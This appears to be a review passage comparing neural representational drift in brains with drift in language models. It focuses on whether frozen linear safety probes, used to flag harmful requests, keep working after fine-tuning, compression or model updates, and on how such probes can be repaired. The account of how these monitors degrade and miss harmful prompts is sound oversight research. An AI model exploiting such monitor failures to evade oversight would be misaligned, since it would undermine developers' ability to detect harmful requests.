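Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, tracked features, which are patterns of activity spread across many neurons. They used a *crosscoder*, a separate network trained to describe several checkpoints with one shared list of features. In Pythia-1B, accuracy on grammar tests leveled off after about 4 billion training tokens. Most of the top features for subject-verb agreement were important both at that point and at 286 billion tokens, but new ones kept appearing. Early features often responded to particular words or word endings, while later ones responded to broader categories, such as nouns formed from verbs.

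A crosscoder can treat a feature as the same even if different neurons carry it, because it learns a separate set of weights for every checkpoint. This makes it similar to the alignment methods neuroscientists use to match recordings from different days. If two neurons swapped roles, Wilam's method would detect a change wherever the swap moved a neuron into or out of a carrier set, but a crosscoder could describe both checkpoints with the same features. Persistent features are good evidence that a model still uses the same distinctions, but a later part of the model with fixed weights might no longer be able to read them.

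Using a single fixed set of features would make such a change visible. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) did this during a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. The overlap between the features active at the start and those active later fell smoothly from 1 to 0.716. The training was meant to change the model's behavior, though, so this is not drift in the strict sense.

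The network's design also matters. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, identified the 1% of neurons that contributed most to a model's answers on 906 simple items, such as the capital of a country. In OLMo-7B, where every neuron processes every token, the overlap in these neurons between successive checkpoints never exceeded about 10% and fell to 4.9%. In OLMoE-1B-7B, which sends each token through only a few of many small subnetworks, the overlap rose to 44%. The two models had different training data, which may explain part of the gap. The models may also still have been learning the facts, which could explain some of the turnover.

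### How similar is this to drift in the brain?

Van der Veldt and colleagues define drift as change at constant performance, which covers both brains and artificial networks. OpenCoder meets this definition for the 16 constructs whose behavior Wilam could measure, even though the model was still learning other things.

Language models differ from brains mainly in how the rest of the system adjusts when one part drifts. Training uses the error in the model's prediction to adjust weights in every layer, so when one layer's activity changes, training also corrects the layers that take it as input. Researchers know of no equally detailed error signal in the brain. Drift in a language model shows that a network can reorganize without changing its behavior, but it does not explain how one brain area could adjust to another's changing code.

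A language model's weights change only during training, so once training stops, the same input will produce the same internal activity next year, apart from tiny rounding differences. A mouse's hippocampal neurons change even when the mouse stays in its cage. Van der Veldt and colleagues point out that some methods for keeping artificial networks able to learn make them more like the brain in this respect. These methods reset weights or pull them back toward their random starting values, much as synapses in the brain form and disappear even when there is nothing to learn. Combined with a method that prevents forgetting, this could in principle make old representations drift while the network still performs the old tasks.

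## Does a probe fitted to a language model survive further training?

Further training often spoils a probe that worked well on the original model, although the information the probe detected usually survives. Developers use probes to monitor models for harmful requests and other problems, and they regularly update those models. If they update a model but not its probe, the probe is a fixed readout of a network that may have changed, much like the day-1 decoders that Rule and colleagues tested on later recordings from the mouse parietal cortex.

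To make a linear probe, a researcher labels a few hundred prompts, for instance as harmful or harmless, then runs the model on each one and records the activity at one layer, a list of several thousand numbers. The probe's score is a weighted sum of these numbers, as in a linear decoder for neurons, plus a fixed offset. Logistic regression, a standard fitting procedure, chooses the weights and offset so that the score tends to be positive for harmful prompts and negative for harmless ones. The researcher then freezes the probe, keeping its weights and offset unchanged. After an update, the researcher runs the new model on prompts that weren't used in the fitting and scores them with the frozen probe.

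The usual measure of accuracy is the *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two harmful prompts score 3 and 1, and two harmless ones score 2 and 0. The harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

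### Compression and fine-tuning

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes on two models, Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion weights) and Qwen2.5-7B (about 7 billion). For each of four concepts at each of six layers per model, Duan fitted five probes to different subsets of the data. With twelve kinds of update, some available for only one model, there were 2,520 combinations to test.

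Duan decided beforehand to count a fall in AUC of 0.05 or more as large. A fall from 0.95 to 0.90, for example, doubles the share of pairs the probe puts in the wrong order. A probe whose AUC ended below 0.70 counted as unusable.

Five of the updates compressed the model by storing its weights with fewer bits. Only 1.9% of the 840 compression cells showed a large drop, and no probe became unusable. The other seven updates involved *fine-tuning*, a short period of further training on a narrower set of examples. Duan fine-tuned the models to follow instructions, refuse unsafe requests or remove personal details from text, each time changing only a small set of extra weights called an adapter. About 43% of the fine-tuning cells showed a large drop, and the figure rose to 54% when Duan fine-tuned an already compressed model. About 14% of the probes became unusable.

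Merging an adapter into the original weights made almost no difference, so the fine-tuning itself caused the damage, not the way the adapter ran. Unlike fine-tuning, compression aims to preserve a model's output, and it seems to preserve most of the internal activity too.

The concept also mattered a great deal. These figures cover all twelve kinds of update:

| Concept | Median AUC before the update | Large drops | Unusable afterwards |
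|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | 0.85 | 57% | 28% |
| Harmfulness | 0.95 | 36% | 4% |
| High stakes | 0.98 | 21% | 4% |
| Refusal | 0.99 | 8% | 0% |

The probes for private information were the weakest from the start, and one of the three fine-tuning tasks trained the models on that same kind of text. By contrast, the refusal probes stayed fairly stable even when Duan fine-tuned the models to refuse unsafe requests. But these probes separated requests that a model should refuse from harmless ones that sound similar, so they detected a property of the prompt rather than the model's decision to refuse.

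The evidence is more limited than the number of cells suggests, because the main fine-tuning results come from only four adapters per model, tested many times with different layers and overlapping versions of the same probes. The gap between compression and fine-tuning is probably too large to result from this design alone, but the exact percentages could be quite different for other models.

### Has the information moved or disappeared?

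A frozen probe can fail because the model has lost the information, or because a different pattern of activity now carries it. To find out which, Duan fitted new probes to the updated models in 42 cells. The new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC. If an update lowered the AUC from 0.90 to 0.80, recovering 98.1% of the loss would raise it to about 0.898. The updated models still carried the information, although a new probe may rely partly on different clues from the old one.

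Fitting a new probe requires labeled prompts. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels, by running the same prompts through the old and new models and finding a map that turned the new activity back into the old. Suppose a model's activity consists of two numbers, and the probe's score is the first. Three prompts produce (3, 1), (1, 2) and (−2, 0) in the old model. After the update they produce (1, 3), (2, 1) and (0, −2), so the frozen probe puts the first two prompts in the wrong order. Comparing the pairs shows that the two numbers have swapped places, and swapping them back restores the old scores without anyone having to label which prompts are harmful.

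Duan tried this realignment in 216 cells. The frozen probe needed no repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired the other 111. A probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUC, which is a lenient criterion, but many repairs were nearly complete. Probes for private information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, and realignment returned them to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Realignment failed when Duan shuffled the prompts, so it depended on comparing the two models' responses to the same prompt.

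A brain area can't make this comparison, because it can't run today's stimulus through last month's neurons. The adaptive readouts simulated by Rule and O'Leary and by Micou and O'Leary instead had to adjust in small steps as the code changed. Duan's result suggests that fine-tuning changes the code in a fairly simple way, but a downstream brain area might still be unable to adjust to such a change.

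Probes failed more completely in Dingeto (2026), *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, which used small eight-layer models trained from scratch on artificial stories. In all three models tested, the probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. A map fitted without labels restored accuracy in all nine cases, including some that moved a probe between separately trained models. In the three cases examined more closely, rotating the activity recovered only about half of the loss. Recovering nearly all of it also required changes such as stretching, along 16 to 64 of the 256 dimensions. Some of Dingeto's similar models trained for only 3,000 steps, so another 1,500 is a large addition, which may partly explain why the probes failed so quickly.

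Further training can also make information harder for any linear probe to decode. Dingeto gave Pythia-160M, a small language model, an extra training objective that kept 64 chosen words easy to decode. New probes for these words then reached an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. After 250 steps of fine-tuning without the extra objective, freshly fitted probes reached only 0.83 to 0.85, and after 2,000 steps they did little better than probes on a model never trained with that objective. A signal may therefore fade when training no longer rewards it. Realigning the old probe with a linear map can't fix this, because the realigned probe is still a linear probe of the new activity and can't beat the best new one.

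### Why a rotation can leave a probe intact

A model's activity can change a lot without affecting a frozen probe. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes to detect harmful requests from the activity of four base models, which had not been trained as assistants. Tsatsos then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each model. One was a chat model trained to follow instructions, and the other was a *distilled* model, trained on reasoning written by a stronger model.

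In each model, Tsatsos measured the direction from the average activity for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones. It turned by 17° to 35° between the base models and their successors, but the probes' AUC, initially 0.88 to 0.93, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts, the AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

This is possible because changes in a probe's null space do not affect its scores. Suppose a probe uses only the first of two numbers, and the average activity is (0, 0) for safe prompts and (4, 0) for unsafe ones. If an update moves the unsafe average to (4, 2), the direction between the averages turns by about 27°, but the average scores stay the same. In a simple model where activity varies equally in every direction, turning the difference between the classes by an angle θ without changing its length would multiply the probe's separation of them by cos θ.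 For the distilled models, this predicts that the probes would keep 82% to 86% of their separation. They kept 88% to 98%, so some of the movement probably lay in directions that did not affect their scores.

These results conflict less with Duan's than they seem to. Tsatsos's main prompt set, XSTest, is the one Duan used for refusal, the most stable of the four concepts. Tsatsos also chose the layer where safe and unsafe prompts were easiest to separate, while Duan tested six fixed layers.

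The probes may also have survived partly because they detected alarming words. On XSTest, they clearly beat a classifier given only the prompt's text. On the second set, their advantage shrank to as little as 0.03 in AUC, and they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Any successor model still has to process those words, so a probe that partly depends on them could keep working even if a subtler signal of harm had changed.

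Much of the change in a probe's direction may happen in the first stage of training after the base model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probes for whether a model is aware that it is being tested, using successive versions of the Olmo models. The probe direction in the base model differed from those in later versions by about 44° in the smaller model and 34° in the larger. The directions in the later versions were all within about 4° of one another.

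### Alarms that go off too often

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but an alarm also needs a threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds so that their probes flagged 1% of harmless prompts. They then kept the probes and thresholds fixed across 16 updates between public models. They tested two of the updates on a second set of prompts, for a total of 18 comparisons.

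False alarms at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, where a base version of Mistral-7B became a chat model, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC changed by only 0.0058. By Duan's criteria, none of the comparisons showed a large drop or an unusable probe.

An equal shift in all the scores can produce this combination. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold that 1% of them exceed lies about 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If every score, harmful or harmless, rises by 1.3 standard deviations, about 15% of the harmless prompts will exceed the threshold. The AUC stays the same because the order of the scores does not change. In the real updates, the spread of the scores often changed as well.

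The shift can also be in the opposite direction. When one chat version of Mistral-7B replaced another, the probe caught 37% of harmful prompts, down from 74%, although the AUC hardly changed.

Shire and Kim corrected the false-alarm rate by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold. In the nine comparisons from the first part of their study, this brought the average rate to within 2% of its target. This resembles the fix for T5's cursor decoder, where subtracting the new average activity corrected a steady pull to one side. Realignment worked less well. The false-alarm rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one kind of map, and in 13 with a rotation. Duan's 111 successful repairs therefore do not show that the old alarm thresholds would have worked.

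### When the probe works but the answers change

Even a probe that stays accurate may not show how the model will behave. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared probes with the models' own answers in six base models and their later versions. One test asked whether statements were true, including negated ones such as "Paris is not in Japan". Probes detected the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models' answers did not reflect it until after further training. In a second test, probes distinguished German texts written by people from AI-generated ones, but the models' answers often reversed the two, and further training made the answers worse on average.

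Laubrock also swapped internal activity between earlier and later versions of some models. From the middle layers onward, the change in the answers depended on activity at the positions after the relevant text, where the model processes the question and prepares its answer. So the model's own readout had changed, although a probe could still detect the same information.

A model's performance and the accuracy of probes fitted to it can also change differently during reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked a model over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on computer code. The model's accuracy on a memory test fell from 59% to 51%, while the accuracy of probes refitted during training showed no clear trend. According to the study, this does not prove that the information stayed constant.

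A probe refitted later in training can be more accurate than the original. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fitted new probes for truth at successive stages of training OLMo-3 7B. When fitted on a million labeled examples, the probes' error fell from 0.286 early in training to 0.111 in the finished base model, and fell again with later training. A frozen probe may therefore keep its original accuracy but miss information that has since become easier to decode.

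### Has anyone followed a goal signal through training?

All of these probes detect properties of a text or a situation, such as whether a request is harmful, rather than what a model is trying to achieve. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have identified a goal signal in a trained agent, followed it through further training, and tested at each stage whether the agent's behavior still depends on it. Several studies have done parts of this.

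In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested whether goals persist through further training, but they only observed behavior and did not look for the goals inside the network. They trained agents to reach an object of a certain color and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of them to reach a different object. Afterwards, they placed the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first. Features of the first goal still attracted the agents, even those the second goal lacked. As with outcome devaluation in rats, ordinary performance would not have revealed this, because the training mazes contained only one goal.

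*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) describes "value neurons" that predict whether a language model will answer a problem correctly. They are the closest thing to a value signal, with value meaning expected success. Silencing value neurons that made up 1% of a single early layer reduced one model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 75% to between 1% and 37%, depending on the layer, while silencing random neurons had almost no effect. Two models trained separately with reinforcement learning from the same base shared more of these neurons than chance would predict, which suggests that some kept their role.

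Xu and colleagues compared two finished models and did not follow one signal through training. They also call their causal evidence preliminary, partly because some of the neurons they chose may just have unusually large activity, so silencing them could disrupt the layer for unrelated reasons. A model can also predict that it will succeed at a task whatever its goal is.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that a signal affects behavior. The agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Linear probes could detect where the agent planned to move and push each box, and changing the activity that carried these plans steered the agent along a different route. The plans appeared during training at about the time the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time. However,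 the plans were all routes to the same goal, because the goal in Sokoban never changes.

Brown and Young's mazes would suit the missing experiment because the experimenters control when the goal changes. But a frozen probe for a goal would be harder to interpret than one for harmful requests. A harmful request is still harmful after an update, so the old labels remain correct, whereas an agent's goal may change with training. If a probe for "heading for the red cross" stopped working, the signal might have moved, or the agent might no longer be pursuing the cross. Testing which object the agent chooses would help tell these apart. Experimenters would also have to alter the signal at each stage to find out whether it still influenced that choice.
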